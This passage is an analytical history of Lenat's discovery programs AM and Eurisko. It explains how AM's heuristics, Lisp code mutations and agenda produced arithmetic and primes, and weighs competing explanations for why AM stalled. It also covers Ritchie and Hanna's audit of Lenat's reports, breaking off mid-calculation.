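# Why AM and Eurisko Succeeded and Then Stalled: Representation, Method and the Case for Self-Improving AI

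## What AM and Eurisko did, and what has to be explained

AM and Eurisko were computer programs that Douglas Lenat wrote to make discoveries rather than solve problems set by someone else. AM, which he finished at Stanford University in 1976, started from a small stock of ideas about sets, went on to define numbers, arithmetic and the primes, and then stalled. Lenat worked on Eurisko from 1976 to about 1984 to try to get past that point. He wanted it to discover new rules for making discoveries as well as new concepts. People still cite both programs in arguments about self-improving AI, because a program that improves its own methods of discovery is a small-scale example of such an AI.

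In his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), Lenat set out to show that one part of mathematical research, proposing worthwhile concepts and conjectures, could be done by heuristic search. A search program starts from a position, applies operators that produce new positions, and picks one to work from next. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, with a condition and an action, that suggests, makes or judges a move. In most search programs of the time, a generator listed every legal move and the heuristics pruned the list. AM had no such generator. Its heuristics proposed the moves, so removing one made the search smaller. Lenat wrote in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a later version of the thesis's evaluation chapter, that AM "would just sit there" if all its heuristics were removed.

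### Lisp, slots and the agenda

Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, and much of the later argument depends on that choice. The name is short for "list processing" (Berkeley and Bobrow, 1966). A list is a row of items in parentheses, and each item is either a single symbol (an atom) or another list. The basic function CAR returns the first item of a list, and CDR returns the rest. Griffith's *An Introduction to LISP* gives the example of applying CDR to (DON'T GO AWAY), which returns (GO AWAY). Lisp programs are themselves lists, so one program can take another apart, remove a piece, and run what remains.

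AM kept each mathematical concept as a record with about 25 named slots, which Lenat called facets. The record for prime numbers had slots for definitions, examples, generalizations, specializations and conjectures, among others, and a worth of 800 out of 1,000. The definition slot held a characteristic function, a small program that tests whether something falls under the concept. For primes, one such function counts a number's divisors and returns true if there are two. Most slots of most concepts started out empty. AM worked entirely by filling them in and checking the entries, and it created new concepts in the process.

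AM started with 115 concepts and 242 heuristics (Lenat often rounds the second figure to 250). The concepts included sets, lists and "bags", which are unordered collections that allow repeats; operations on these, such as union and insertion; equality; and some operations that act on other operations, such as Compose, which chains two of them together. AM did not start with numbers. It also had no concept of proof, so its conjectures were only ever regularities in its stored examples.

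A ranked list of tasks, the agenda, decided what happened next. A typical task was "fill in examples of primes". Heuristics put tasks on the agenda along with reasons, each reason carrying a number, and AM repeatedly took the top task and ran the heuristics relevant to it. Running a heuristic could do three things: fill a slot, create a concept, or propose another task. The ranking came from one formula:

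priority = R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

Here R is the square root of the sum of the squared reason ratings, divided by 1,000 and capped at 1. Lenat's worked example is the task of checking examples of primes. Its four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, give R = 0.648. The action, slot and concept have worths of 100, 700 and 800, so the bracket comes to 630 and the priority to 408. The priority also set the task's processor time, in seconds, at roughly a tenth of its value, or about 41 seconds here.

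Lenat described this formula as an ad hoc guess, and his experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered. In one of them AM alternated between the best task and a random task from the agenda, and slowed down by only a factor of two. This is a slightly awkward result, because Lenat also held that AM's apparent intelligence lay mostly in how it ordered the agenda. (It is less awkward than it looks, perhaps. Every task on the agenda was there because some heuristic had proposed it, so even the random picks had been through one filter.)

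### From equality to Goldbach's conjecture

The thesis describes AM's discoveries in a transcript, a prose commentary and a task-by-task list. These accounts come from different runs and differ in some details, but the main sequence of discoveries is the same in all three.

AM looked for examples of equality by drawing random pairs from about a hundred stored structures and applying a true-or-false test for equality to each pair. According to *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), an appendix to the thesis, about one pair in a hundred passed. Lenat had supplied a heuristic for such cases. If a test has been tried enough times and has succeeded at least once, but less than 5% as often as it has failed, the heuristic proposes the task of generalizing it, because a slightly looser test might be more interesting.

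What AM had to loosen was a short recursive program, that is, one that calls itself. In simplified form:

```
Equal(x, y):
  if x or y is an atom or an empty list:
      true when x and y are the same, otherwise false
  otherwise, both of these must hold:
      Equal(CAR x, CAR y)
      Equal(CDR x, CDR y)
```

Another heuristic was to delete one of two joined tests, provided that the remaining definition still called itself. This is code mutation, a way of creating concepts by editing the text of a definition. Deleting the CAR line leaves a program that goes through both lists without comparing their items and returns true if the lists end together. Given (A B) and (C D), Equal immediately returns false because A is not C, while the mutated version removes items until both lists are empty and returns true. AM had made the concept "same size", and the human's part in this step was to name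 it.

Deleting the CDR line instead gives a program that looks at the first item of each list, then the first item of that item, and so on. *Traces of AM in Action* notes that this variant would also have served as a basis for numbers, with the depth of nested parentheses representing the number. AM didn't pursue it far because most of its stored lists were only one level deep, though they varied a lot in length. The contents of the example slots, along with the heuristics and the code, therefore helped determine which variant succeeded.

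Next came Canonize, an operation that Lenat had included among the starting concepts. It takes two tests, one looser than the other, and tries to build a function f that puts things into a standard form, such that

Same-size(x, y) holds exactly when Equal(f(x), f(y)) holds.

AM assembled f from small experiments. Changing the type of a structure (a set into a list, say) made no difference to Same-size, so f could convert every structure to a single type. Reordering the items made no difference either, which left sets and bags as candidates. Repeated items did make a difference, which ruled out sets, so f should turn everything into a bag. According to a note on its definition, Same-size ignored the CARs, so f could also replace every item with one fixed symbol, T, turning any three-item structure into (T T T).

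AM called these standard forms canonical bags. The user renamed them "Numbers" and renamed f "Length". Renaming changed how the trace reads but nothing in the code. At this stage, AM had a set of bags of T's and could apply bag operations to them.

When AM restricted those bag operations to the canonical bags, they turned out to be arithmetic. Union became addition, since the union of (T T T) and (T T) is (T T T T T), or 3 + 2 = 5. Intersection became the minimum of two numbers, and bag difference became subtraction. AM reached multiplication in four ways. In one, it replaced every item of one bag with a copy of a second bag and then removed a layer of parentheses; in another, it repeated addition. Coalesce, an operator that uses the same input for both arguments of an operation, turned addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. The user again supplied the familiar names.

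Then AM inverted multiplication. The inverse of Times takes a number and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number, so 18 gives (18), (2 9), (3 6) and (2 3 3). AM composed this inverse with a generalized union to produce "Divisors". The task list in *Results* (1976), the thesis chapter on AM's runs, shows that the user did more here than name concepts. AM was inefficient at finding examples of square roots, factorings and divisors, so the user supplied better algorithms for all three. *Evaluating AM* nonetheless says that the reported discoveries came from "totally unguided runs". The two accounts are compatible if "unguided" means that the user did not steer AM, since the algorithms mostly made it faster.

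The transcript includes 1 among the divisors of 6, and the next step depends on it. But the definition requires factorings to leave out 1, so their union should contain only 2, 3 and 6. Perhaps the user's algorithm put 1 back.

Retellings of AM differ on how it reached the primes, and Lenat's own text has two routes. The main one uses a heuristic about extreme cases: if an operation has had enough trials, and some of its results are of a distinguished kind, define the class of inputs that lead to each such result. The results of Divisors were sets, and AM already had concepts for the empty set and for sets of one, two and three items. It therefore defined four classes of numbers, those with no divisors, one, two and three. (Lenat's short summary says that primes have the minimal number of factors, which blurs this a little. Two divisors was one of four cases that the rule picked out together.)

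In the transcript, AM found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares. AM took their square roots and found that every root had two divisors, and that the square of every two-divisor number had three. This connection raised the interest rating of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600, and the user then named them "Primes". In the run that *Results* lists, AM had first checked the two-divisor numbers on their own and found no pattern.

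A footnote to *Evaluating AM* describes the second route. Every number above zero seemed to be a sum of smaller numbers, and AM had already recorded multiplication as analogous to addition. But some numbers were not products of smaller ones. A heuristic collected these exceptions, which are the primes.

AM then went back to the factorings. Each number's set of factorings always seemed to contain a bag of primes, so AM restricted the inverse of Times to such bags and checked the results. Each of the 17 cases on file had exactly one bag of primes. AM dropped 0 and 1 as boundary cases and printed the conjecture that every number above 1 is the product of a unique bag of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. The user named it "unique factorization".

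AM followed the same steps with addition and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the printout, the first conjecture is rated as possibly very useful and Goldbach's as "cute but useless". Both ratings came from a single stored rule, though they sound like mathematical taste. Under that rule, the valuable conjectures are those that tie a concept to the operation it came from. Primes came from divisors, and so from multiplication, which meant that a conjecture about adding primes did not qualify.

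Most of this came from a short list of operators. *Evaluating AM* lists ten ways AM made new concepts, including generalizing, specializing, composing, coalescing, inverting, canonizing and repeating an operation. Lenat remarks there that he dislikes how simple-minded the list makes AM sound. In the chain from equality to Goldbach's conjecture, only the first step deletes part of a definition's code. The later steps mostly combine, restrict or invert concepts AM already had.

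### The stall, and Lenat's first explanation of it

AM grew from 115 concepts to about 300 in a couple of hours of processor time. *Evaluating AM* sorts the roughly 200 new ones according to Lenat's own judgment. About 130 were acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were, in Lenat's words, "real losers". One of them tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. AM's hit rate, the share of new concepts that prove meaningful and useful, was therefore about 12% if only the significant concepts count, or about 65% if all the acceptable ones do.

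AM produced its good concepts early. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no interesting properties of it, and dropped it. It never reached greatest common divisors without help, nor mastered remainders, and its work in number theory stopped there. Just before Goldbach's conjecture, the transcript shows a warning that no task on the agenda rates above 200. Some of what AM did instead was plainly mechanical, such as composing Compose with itself and then composing the result with itself. Lenat concludes in his thesis that AM's performance degraded more and more as it moved away from its initial concepts.

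Lenat's first explanation, the heuristics explanation, is that AM succeeded through its heuristics and stalled because it could not make new ones. Each heuristic belonged to a concept, and AM applied it to that concept's examples and specializations. The starting concepts had heuristics written by hand, but the concepts AM made had almost none of their own, so AM fell back on more general heuristics, which are weak. By the time it was working on numbers, it was relying on heuristics about objects of any kind.

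AM could write rules for a new concept by filling in a sort of template, but could do little more. The stored rule that marked Goldbach's conjecture down came from such a template. Lenat gave two reasons for this limit. First, heuristics are mostly compiled hindsight, so they are hard to write before anyone has experience with the concept. Second, he had let a heuristic's condition be almost any piece of Lisp code, not foreseeing that AM would need to inspect its own rules or build others like them. This left AM with no practical way to do either.

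This diagnosis is reasonable and fits the way AM faded, but it came only from watching the program. The obvious test, removing selected heuristics and observing the effect, was impractical. *Evaluating AM* says each trial would have taken an hour or two of processor time, and that tracing what each heuristic contributed was not easy either, because many were interwoven in large blocks of code. In other experiments, Lenat found that giving every concept the same initial worth made AM noticeably worse without breaking it, and that removing the concept of equality stopped it from finding numbers. Neither result shows whether AM slowed down because it lacked heuristics or for some other reason. It would have slowed down in much the same way if its operators had begun to produce worse raw material.

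AM may also have stalled because it ran out of computing resources. The thesis says that AM reached its 300 or so concepts "before running out of time/space", and it had only about 100,000 list cells on its machine. *Evaluating AM* considers this explanation but ranks the missing heuristics first.

Eurisko followed directly from the diagnosis. If AM was good at making new concepts but lacked new heuristics, the natural move was to turn heuristics into concepts. In *AM article for AI Handbook*, a draft for a reference work, Lenat (1979) calls this the only real change from AM to Eurisko. Each heuristic, previously an opaque piece of Lisp, would become a record with slots, like Primes or Union. The rules that worked on slots could then work on each other. For example, the rule for generalizing anything with very few examples could in principle apply to another rule that hardly ever fired, and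 loosen that rule's condition. Lenat hypothesized that inventing heuristics required no special machinery, because AM's most general rules already contained what was needed. Lenat (1983) built this into a model of how theories form from observation, in which the same process produces new heuristics and new concepts. In practice, new heuristics proved much harder to get than he had expected.

That difficulty is partly why the heuristics explanation did not remain the only one. Lenat himself, with John Seely Brown, later attributed much of AM's success to a match between short Lisp programs and elementary mathematics. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna doubted that the published reports showed how AM worked.

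This report has to explain what made AM productive for a couple of hours, what stopped it, and what the answer implies for AI that improves itself. If AM lacked only the ability to write heuristics, then a program with that ability might have kept going, and the obstacle to self-improvement was one identifiable missing part. If AM instead relied on something Lenat had built in without noticing, such as a language that happened to suit the subject, then a program that rewrites its own rules could still stall. To prevent that, someone would first have to understand what AM had relied on.

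## The builder's analysis: how Lisp fitted elementary mathematics

By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation of why AM worked, called here the Lisp-fit explanation. *EURISKO*, his long account of the later program's design and results, describes AM as essentially an automatic programming system, meaning a program that writes other programs. AM's basic moves were small changes to pieces of Lisp code, which produced good mathematics only because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related.

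Lenat changed his mind because of Eurisko's trouble with heuristics. Operators that had worked on mathematics produced almost nothing useful when applied to heuristics, so he looked for a difference between the two subjects and found it in the code the program used to represent them. He repeated the argument in a paper with John Seely Brown, which appeared in a short version in 1983 and a longer one in 1984 that was partly a reply to Ritchie and Hanna's audit.

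### Two lines of Lisp

Lenat's example is a concept called SetOfSets. Its characteristic function is two lines long:

```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

λ marks s as the input. (Defn Set) fetches the program that tests whether something is a set, Apply* runs that program on s, and EVERY runs it on each item in s. So the function returns true if s and every item in s are sets.

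Now suppose AM has the task of generalizing this concept. One available move is to replace Set by List in both places, which gives a test for lists whose items are all lists. AM simply assumed that the new code defined some concept, similar to SetOfSets but broader. It opened a new record and put the code in the definition slot. Only later, if the agenda got round to it, did AM look for examples or conjectures. Nothing in the edit required AM to know what a list of lists is or why anyone would want one. (People do want them. A table of figures is a list of lists.)

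Lenat works through only this one edit, but others are easy to try by hand. Replacing just the first Set gives lists of sets, and replacing just the second gives sets of lists. Swapping EVERY for a function that asks for at least one gives sets that contain some set. Deleting the second test gives plain sets, which AM already had. Deleting the first gives any structure whose items are all sets, though the code may crash on an input with no items. Changing AND to OR gives every set plus an odd collection of other things, which is hard to see a use for. Four of these six edits give something that a mathematician could plausibly name, which is a high rate for blind editing, since most computer code stops working if someone swaps a word in it.

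This is why Lenat concluded that AM had been searching a space of "small Lisp predicates" (functions that return true or false) and not a space of mathematical concepts. To search mathematics directly, AM would have had to choose each new concept by its meaning. Instead, it changed a concept's code without regard to meaning, then ran the result on examples to determine what the new code defined. The heuristics still chose which concept to work on and judged the results. The code changes produced useful concepts because so many of the short programs near a useful short program are useful too.

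Lenat wrote that AM's success, seen this way, looks much more like a fluke. He credited John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and Alonzo Church, the logician whose notation for functions Lisp borrows. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1986), a report on rebuilding Eurisko at MIT, uses the term "tightness" to mean that small changes in the text of a definition produce meaningful changes in what it defines. AM's representation was tight for elementary mathematics, though Lenat had not planned this.

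### Form, content and bags

If AM edited text without regard to meaning, when did the text become mathematics? Lenat and Brown raised this as a question about form and content, asking where the meaning of an AM concept resides. The form of SetOfSets is eleven symbols. Its content is the class of things those symbols pick out, which AM could access only by running the code on examples. A human who reads the trace adds everything he or she already knows about sets.

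The clearest case is when Lenat, as AM's user, renamed its canonical bags "Numbers". Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, a later paper on the same project, points out that AM had only defined a special sort of bag with interesting properties. Lenat supplied the connection to number when he chose the name. Haase allows that this may be only a philosophical complaint, since a program that treats its bags exactly as people treat numbers will arrive at the same arithmetic. That seems right for the arithmetic itself, because Goldbach's conjecture has the same examples and exceptions whatever name the user types. The complaint has more force when people read a trace of AM's work, because they see the word "Primes" and credit AM with more than a class of bags.

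Lenat is harder on AM about its bags than Haase is. He advises builders of discovery programs to avoid well-explored subjects, because these already have good representations. The builder will probably give the program one at the start, and its discoveries will then come too easily. His example is AM, which started with the concept of a bag, the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. He therefore thought its later discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

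AM stored factorings as bags, so 12 has exactly one bag of primes, (2 2 3). If AM had stored them as lists, in which order matters, 12 would have had three: (2 2 3), (2 3 2) and (3 2 2). The conjecture of unique factorization would then have failed on its first few examples. Sets would have been worse, because a set cannot hold 2 twice, so no set of primes multiplies to 12. Addition would also fail with sets. If (T) represents 1, the union of (T) and (T) is still (T), which makes 1 + 1 equal 1.

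The name "Lisp-fit" is too narrow, because the lucky fit also included the kinds of structure that Lenat had supplied along with the language. This makes the explanation more believable but harder to test, since an experimenter who rewrote AM in another language but kept the bags would remove only part of the fit.

### What a few extra symbols cost

Lenat thought that when a program explores without using meaning, its success depends mainly on brevity. If the useful concepts are short expressions in the program's language, it will often find them even with little knowledge of the subject. He gave no numbers for this, so the ones below are illustrative and do not come from AM.

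Take a language with 30 primitive symbols, and ignore grammar, so that any string of symbols counts as a candidate definition. There are 30ⁿ strings of length n. Suppose a concept takes 4 symbols in one language and 8 in another. The cost of reaching it by listing every string then goes up by a factor of

30⁸ / 30⁴ = 30⁴ = 810,000.

A program that checks a thousand candidates a second gets through all the 4-symbol strings in under 14 minutes but takes about 21 years to get through the 8-symbol strings. Grammar rules out most strings in any real language, but the number of legal ones still grows exponentially with length.

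A standard result about description length, the invariance theorem, seems at first to make the choice of language unimportant. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x in language A. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. It doesn't depend on x, so anyone who wants to measure the complexity of very long objects can ignore it. A search program cannot. If a definition is c symbols longer, then the number of candidates goes up by a factor of 30ᶜ, so an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative cost in search. With c = 4 this is the factor of 810,000 again, and a real interpreter takes far more than four symbols. (The theorem gives only an upper bound. A particular concept may be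 just as short in A as in B, and then there is no penalty.)

The theorem also suggests a solution. A program can write the interpreter once, keep it, and write all its later definitions in B without rewriting the interpreter for each concept. Adding well-chosen vocabulary to a language has the same effect on a smaller scale, and Lenat ended up doing something close to this with Eurisko.

AM made new definitions by changing a working one in a place or two, rather than building them from nothing. SetOfSets, for example, has 11 symbols, and there are about 18 quadrillion strings of that length. In a definition of n symbols, with 29 alternatives for each, there are 29n ways to change one symbol and 29² × n(n − 1)/2 ways to change two.

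| Symbols in the definition | Variants with one change | Variants with two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 37,845 |
| 20 | 580 | 159,790 |
| 60 | 1,740 | 1,488,570 |
| 200 | 5,800 | 16,735,900 |

Ten symbols is about the length of SetOfSets, and 200 symbols is perhaps half a page. Going from 10 symbols to 200 multiplies the number of one-change variants by 20 and the number of two-change variants by about 440. If the number of good variants stays the same, the hit rate falls by the same factors.

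But a longer definition also has more places where a sensible change could go, and if their number grows in proportion to the total number of variants, the hit rate needn't fall. The growing number of variants therefore explains a stall only if the parts of a long program also depend on one another, so that a change in one place spoils something elsewhere. Suppose AM changes one symbol in a definition of n symbols, and each of the others has an independent 2% chance of depending on it. The chance that the change spoils nothing is then 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, which is 83% for 10 symbols and less than 2% for 200.

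Lenat does make this assumption when he discusses Eurisko's attempts to improve Lisp programs, including its own. He describes a large program as thousands of pieces in a kind of unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change produces an error.

### Why the hit rate fell

Lenat's new account of the stall follows from this. As AM went on, Lenat says, the definitions of its new concepts grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The operators that had done so well on two lines of code could not keep up their hit rate on half a page. He lists four remedies and says that AM needed at least one of them:

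- new operators for making concepts, which he thought would never turn up very often;
- new heuristics to guide the existing operators, so that AM would not have to rely on lucky syntax;
- a new set of slots, or programming primitives other than Lisp's, so that the definitions would be short again;
- a good interface to a human expert, who would work alongside the program.

He rated the new slots and the human partner as the most powerful and plausible. He intended Eurisko for fields that had no experts yet, where a human partner is less useful, so that left the slots. But in 1976 he had chosen the heuristics, and he says he didn't consider changing the slots until 1979.

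Lenat never quite dropped the heuristics explanation. The abstract of *EURISKO* still says that AM ultimately failed "apparently" because it could not discover new heuristics, while the body of the paper says that the definitions outgrew the operators. The two explanations are partly compatible. Lenat argues that when the operators suit the representation, most of their results are meaningful and little guidance is needed, but when they are badly mismatched, even good heuristics may not help. While the match holds, as it did early in AM's run, a shortage of heuristics looks like the main problem because nothing else is visibly wrong. This explains fairly well how he could have misdiagnosed AM the first time. He now thought that finding new heuristics mattered less than keeping a suitable representation, which reversed his earlier priorities.

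The evidence that long definitions stopped AM is rather thin. The growth of definitions from a couple of lines to half a page is Lenat's summary of what he saw, and *EURISKO* has no table that compares the length of each concept's definition with its value. Some of AM's known failures also fit the account badly. The "real loser" built from equality and insertion takes hardly any code, and composing Compose with itself is also short if AM could refer to Compose by name.

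It is also a little puzzling that the definitions grew at all. SetOfSets refers to Set by name, so each mention of Set adds only one symbol, however long the definition of Set is. If AM had written every definition this way, each new concept would have been a line or two of code built on the previous one.

Haase calls Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete. By his count, multiplication was only one syntactic step from AM's starting concepts and the Divisors operation only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. But he thinks AM owed at least as much to the way it extended its own vocabulary, turning its results into concepts, such as numbers and primes, and using those as building blocks for the next round.

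But naming things also multiplies the choices, and Haase works out how fast in his 1987 paper. If each operator combines at most k concepts, the number of definitions that one round can produce is a polynomial of degree k in the number of concepts, which is manageable. Once the results can themselves be combined, the growth becomes exponential in the number of rounds. For example, a single operator that combines two concepts can be used on AM's 115 starting concepts in 115² = 13,225 ways. If all the results are added to the starting concepts, there are about 178 million ways to use it in the next round.

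In the earlier illustration, a program that names its concepts keeps n small but has more than 30 symbols to choose from. With 300 named concepts as its symbols, there are 300⁴, or 8.1 billion, possible 4-symbol definitions, up from 810,000. So AM could have stalled even if all its definitions had stayed short. It would then have lacked a good way to choose among them, which is closer to what Lenat said in 1976.

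### From sixty lines to three

Eurisko's attempts to write heuristics are better evidence for the Lisp-fit explanation. At first, each heuristic's record relied almost entirely on two slots, IF for the condition and THEN for the action. Each held a large chunk of Lisp, and in many heuristics one of them ran to more than a page. Existing heuristics guided the operators as they combined and altered these chunks, as they had with mathematical definitions. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat writes, and many of the new rules were worse than useless.

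In SetOfSets, for example, AND joins two facts about s, and deleting one gives a looser class, but in ordinary Lisp code AND often means "do this, and if it works, do that". Suppose a rule's condition first checks that a concept has at least three examples and then looks at the third. Deleting the check makes the rule crash when there are too few examples, rather than making it more general. Eurisko had this problem when it removed tests from Lisp functions, and it added its own heuristic that deleting part of an AND is likely to work only where the parts could all be done at the same time.

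Lenat fixed the problem gradually, over about six years, by defining more and more kinds of slot to replace IF and THEN. He read through the code in those two slots, looking for pieces that many rules shared. For instance, many rules printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands there from THEN. The commands could be shorter in the new slot because its definition handled their common details. He did this for one type of test or action after another until no general IF or THEN slot remained.

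The average piece of code on a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. As it did, Lenat reports, the old operators began to produce a high percentage of "winners" again. He concluded that his assumption of 1976 had been the wrong way round. Heuristics are like most subjects, and elementary mathematics is the special case, thanks to Lisp. (He also says that Saul Amarel, in a 1968 paper on how to represent problems, had predicted both the trouble and its solution remarkably well.)

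The set of slots had to grow, because new subjects would otherwise make the code long again. Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In a passage from their 1983 paper, reprinted on the blog page *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown describe finding a suitable representation as a bottleneck for large AI programs, as serious as building better tools for people to enter knowledge.

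The new language shortened the code on each slot, but not necessarily the heuristic as a whole, since Lenat describes it as spreading the same information across dozens of slots. If total length were what mattered, dividing a rule into pieces should have helped only as far as it removed repetition. The more important change was probably that each edit now changed a small piece of a known kind. For example, every entry on the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts was a series of calls that created and set up new records, taking about ten seconds per record. Eurisko could therefore predict what a sensible change to such an entry would look like. Lenat says this foreknowledge allowed it to make meaningful changes almost every time.

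The 2% illustration makes the same point. With five symbols to a line, 60 lines is 300 symbols, and a change to one of them spoils nothing about 0.2% of the time. For 3 lines, or 15 symbols, the figure is 75%, but only if the pieces on different slots don't depend on one another. Cutting the same 300 symbols into 20 pieces at random would leave every dependence in place, so the figure would stay at 0.2%. Somebody has to find a way to divide the code that makes the pieces independent. Lenat says that the new language arose "partly by design and partly by evolution", and that he and Eurisko both looked for new slots. By his account, though, people began this work years before the program could do any of it.

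The before-and-after comparison is also uncontrolled. Lenat gives no hit rates for the 60 lines or the 3 lines, and other things changed during the same years. For instance, he worked with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense AM's mathematical heuristics from more than 240 to 50, and better rules alone could have raised the hit rate. Still, the operators failed on large chunks of code and succeeded on small ones, even though Lenat had spent years expecting the large chunks to work.

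### What would count against it

Lenat admits that the argument is circular. He drew up a list of conditions that make a subject suitable for automated discovery, among them a language that suits the subject and the operators. He based the list on his experience with AM and Eurisko, then used it to explain those same programs. He says that only further work, in new subjects and deeper in the old ones, could test the argument.

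Circularity is hard to avoid while "natural representation" has no meaning apart from success. If a program does well, its representation must have suited the subject, and if it does badly, the representation must not have, so no result could count against the explanation. Lenat's account of Eurisko's work in electronics has a mild form of this problem. The program quickly rediscovered well-known components such as the silicon diode, and Lenat says this was because they were short sentences in the design language he had given it. He is probably right, but he and his colleagues already knew about diodes when they wrote the language.

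Testing the Lisp-fit explanation requires measuring the fit before the program runs. One way is to make every possible single edit to a sample of starting definitions, then have a mathematician who doesn't know the purpose of the exercise count how many results are meaningful. If the explanation is right, the share of meaningful results should predict how well the program does.

An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping AM's starting concepts, operators, heuristics and agenda, but writing the definitions in a language where the same functions take several times as much code and single edits rarely yield anything. If AM then found few good concepts and never reached numbers, the explanation would have passed a serious test. If it still reached numbers and primes at about the same pace, the explanation would be wrong. There is some reason to expect a mixed result. After the edit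 that produced "same size", most of AM's steps worked on whole concepts, and the language of the definitions may have little effect on operators of that kind. Lenat says that the density of good concepts depends on both the operators and the representation, but he emphasizes the representation, while a rival explanation emphasizes the operators.

The account of the stall needs a separate test, and a single run of AM would have provided the data. One could sort the concepts by the length of their definitions and by whether they had specific heuristics of their own. If Lenat was right in 1983, AM should have had trouble with long definitions even early in the run, and short ones should have kept yielding good variants to the end. If he was right in 1976, length should make little difference among concepts with equally good heuristics. Finding many short, worthless definitions late in the run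 would count heavily against the 1983 account. The failed concepts Lenat described lean that way, but they can't settle the question because there are only a handful and he picked them for other reasons.

*EURISKO* reports no test of either kind. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained about this in a 1987 message to other AI researchers. He considered AM a success for AI because its behavior was new and interesting, but a failure of method because nobody had gone on to study why it succeeded and why it stopped. Such studies would have needed either AM's code or a published description complete enough to rebuild the program.

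## Auditing the reports: Ritchie and Hanna's critique and the recovered code

In the early 1980s, few people outside Stanford could run AM or read its code. Most had to rely on Lenat's thesis, which describes the program in English and lists its 242 heuristics in an appendix. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined the thesis to see whether a program built as Lenat described could have done what he reported. The University of Kent issued a first version of their audit in 1981, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version, *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984).

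A reader can do this kind of audit without a computer. For each reported step, the reader looks for a listed rule whose condition held at that moment and whose action gives the reported result. If no rule fits, Lenat may have left one out of the list or described one badly, or a person may have done the step. The reader can rarely tell which from the text alone.

Lenat answered the audit more than once. Miller's *Analogy and Mathematical Reasoning* (1982), a critical survey for a research degree at Edinburgh, discusses a reply that Lenat sent over the ARPAnet in 1981. In October 1982 Lenat drafted an answer that went through the audit page by page. He wrote that looking again at the code of his seven-year-old program "sends shivers down my spine". He strongly agreed with the audit's moral, but wished Ritchie and Hanna had dissected someone else's program.

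Lenat conceded six pages of Ritchie and Hanna's manuscript outright. He wrote that his thesis had been sloppy there, but not too sloppy, because they had worked out the right answer in every case. This is partly fair. Two specialists could guess how AM worked, but nobody else could tell that their guesses were right until Lenat confirmed them.

### The loop and what ran outside it

Lenat presented AM's control structure, the part of the program that decides what runs when, as just the agenda loop, with only four kinds of task: fill in, check, suggest and interest. As Miller points out, if the loop was this simple, all of AM's complicated behavior had to come from the heuristics and the starting concepts. If part of the control was hidden elsewhere in the program, some of the behavior attributed to the heuristics came from that code instead.

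Ritchie and Hanna began by asking how the Lisp code handled the Suggest rules, which propose new tasks. These rules fit the loop awkwardly because the loop runs the rules relevant to the current task, but a program most needs new tasks when it has no good current one. Lenat replied that he had kept the Suggest rules in one big list of their own, and that AM ran all of them whenever the top task's priority fell below a slowly changing threshold. This fits the warning in the transcript, just before Goldbach's conjecture, that no task on the agenda rated above 200. Lenat added that he had moved the rules over the months, first from subdivisions of slots to slots of their own, and finally to the separate list.

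They also asked how a heuristic could have a condition that begins "After trying to...". If AM simply runs every relevant rule whose condition holds, no rule can depend on the others having already run. Lenat answered that AM ran the gathered rules in order and then ran them all a second time, keeping a detailed trace of its work on the task. For example, one rule should apply only if no other rule has found any examples. AM may reach it too early on the first pass, but by the second pass the trace shows that the other rules found none, and the rule can fire.

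Lenat maintained throughout that AM's control structure was as he had reported it, but this is hard to reconcile with his own answers. A threshold, a second pass and a trace all affect which rules run and when, so they are parts of the control structure, and two careful readers could not find them clearly set out in the thesis. These parts are small, and nothing suggests that AM owed its discoveries to them. But if someone rebuilt AM with only the simple loop, a rule that waits for the others to fail might never fire, and the program could run out of good tasks long before the original did.

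### Where the rules were stored

Other points in the audit look like bookkeeping. Ritchie and Hanna proposed grouping the rules for judging interest with the rules for filling in the Worth slot, since an interesting concept is worth more. Lenat agreed that this would have been better and wished he had thought of it, but AM's code did not group them that way. Ritchie and Hanna also questioned some headings in the appendix of heuristics. For example, the appendix listed one group of rules under a heading for filling in Coalesce, the operator that uses one input for both arguments of an operation. In the code, Lenat had stored them more narrowly, as rules for filling in *examples* of Coalesce.

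Where a heuristic was stored mattered because AM used the location to find it. Every heuristic began with a test of the form "the current task is to do A to slot F of concept C", and AM filed the rule under that activity, slot and concept. Lenat left this first test out when he printed the rules, as Ritchie and Hanna had guessed. He wanted to avoid repeating the subsection heading in all 242 rules. Without the test, readers had to rely on the heading to know when a rule applied, and some of the headings were wrong.

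The Coalesce case is easy to repair by guesswork, because an operator that makes new operations must need rules for finding its examples. A rule listed under the wrong heading would be much harder to place if its condition were also vague.

### Two hundred and forty-two rules, or about 150

The appendix prints each heuristic as a separate rule. But Lenat had also written that the rules were blended together in Lisp, and the audit picked this up. He replied that they had misunderstood him. Often there were three rules, say, for producing examples of the same thing, and he had coded them together as one fairly large lump. In the appendix he still listed three. If one counted the lumps, he wrote, the 243 rules came down to about 150, some of them very large. (The same reply also has the usual figure of 242.)

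He did not say how many rules shared a lump, but the two totals set a minimum. If 149 lumps held one rule each, the last would hold the remaining 93. So at least 93 of the 242 listed rules, or 38%, had no separate existence in the code. A more likely arrangement follows his own example. Let s be the number of lumps with one rule and t the number with three:

s + t = 150

s + 3t = 242

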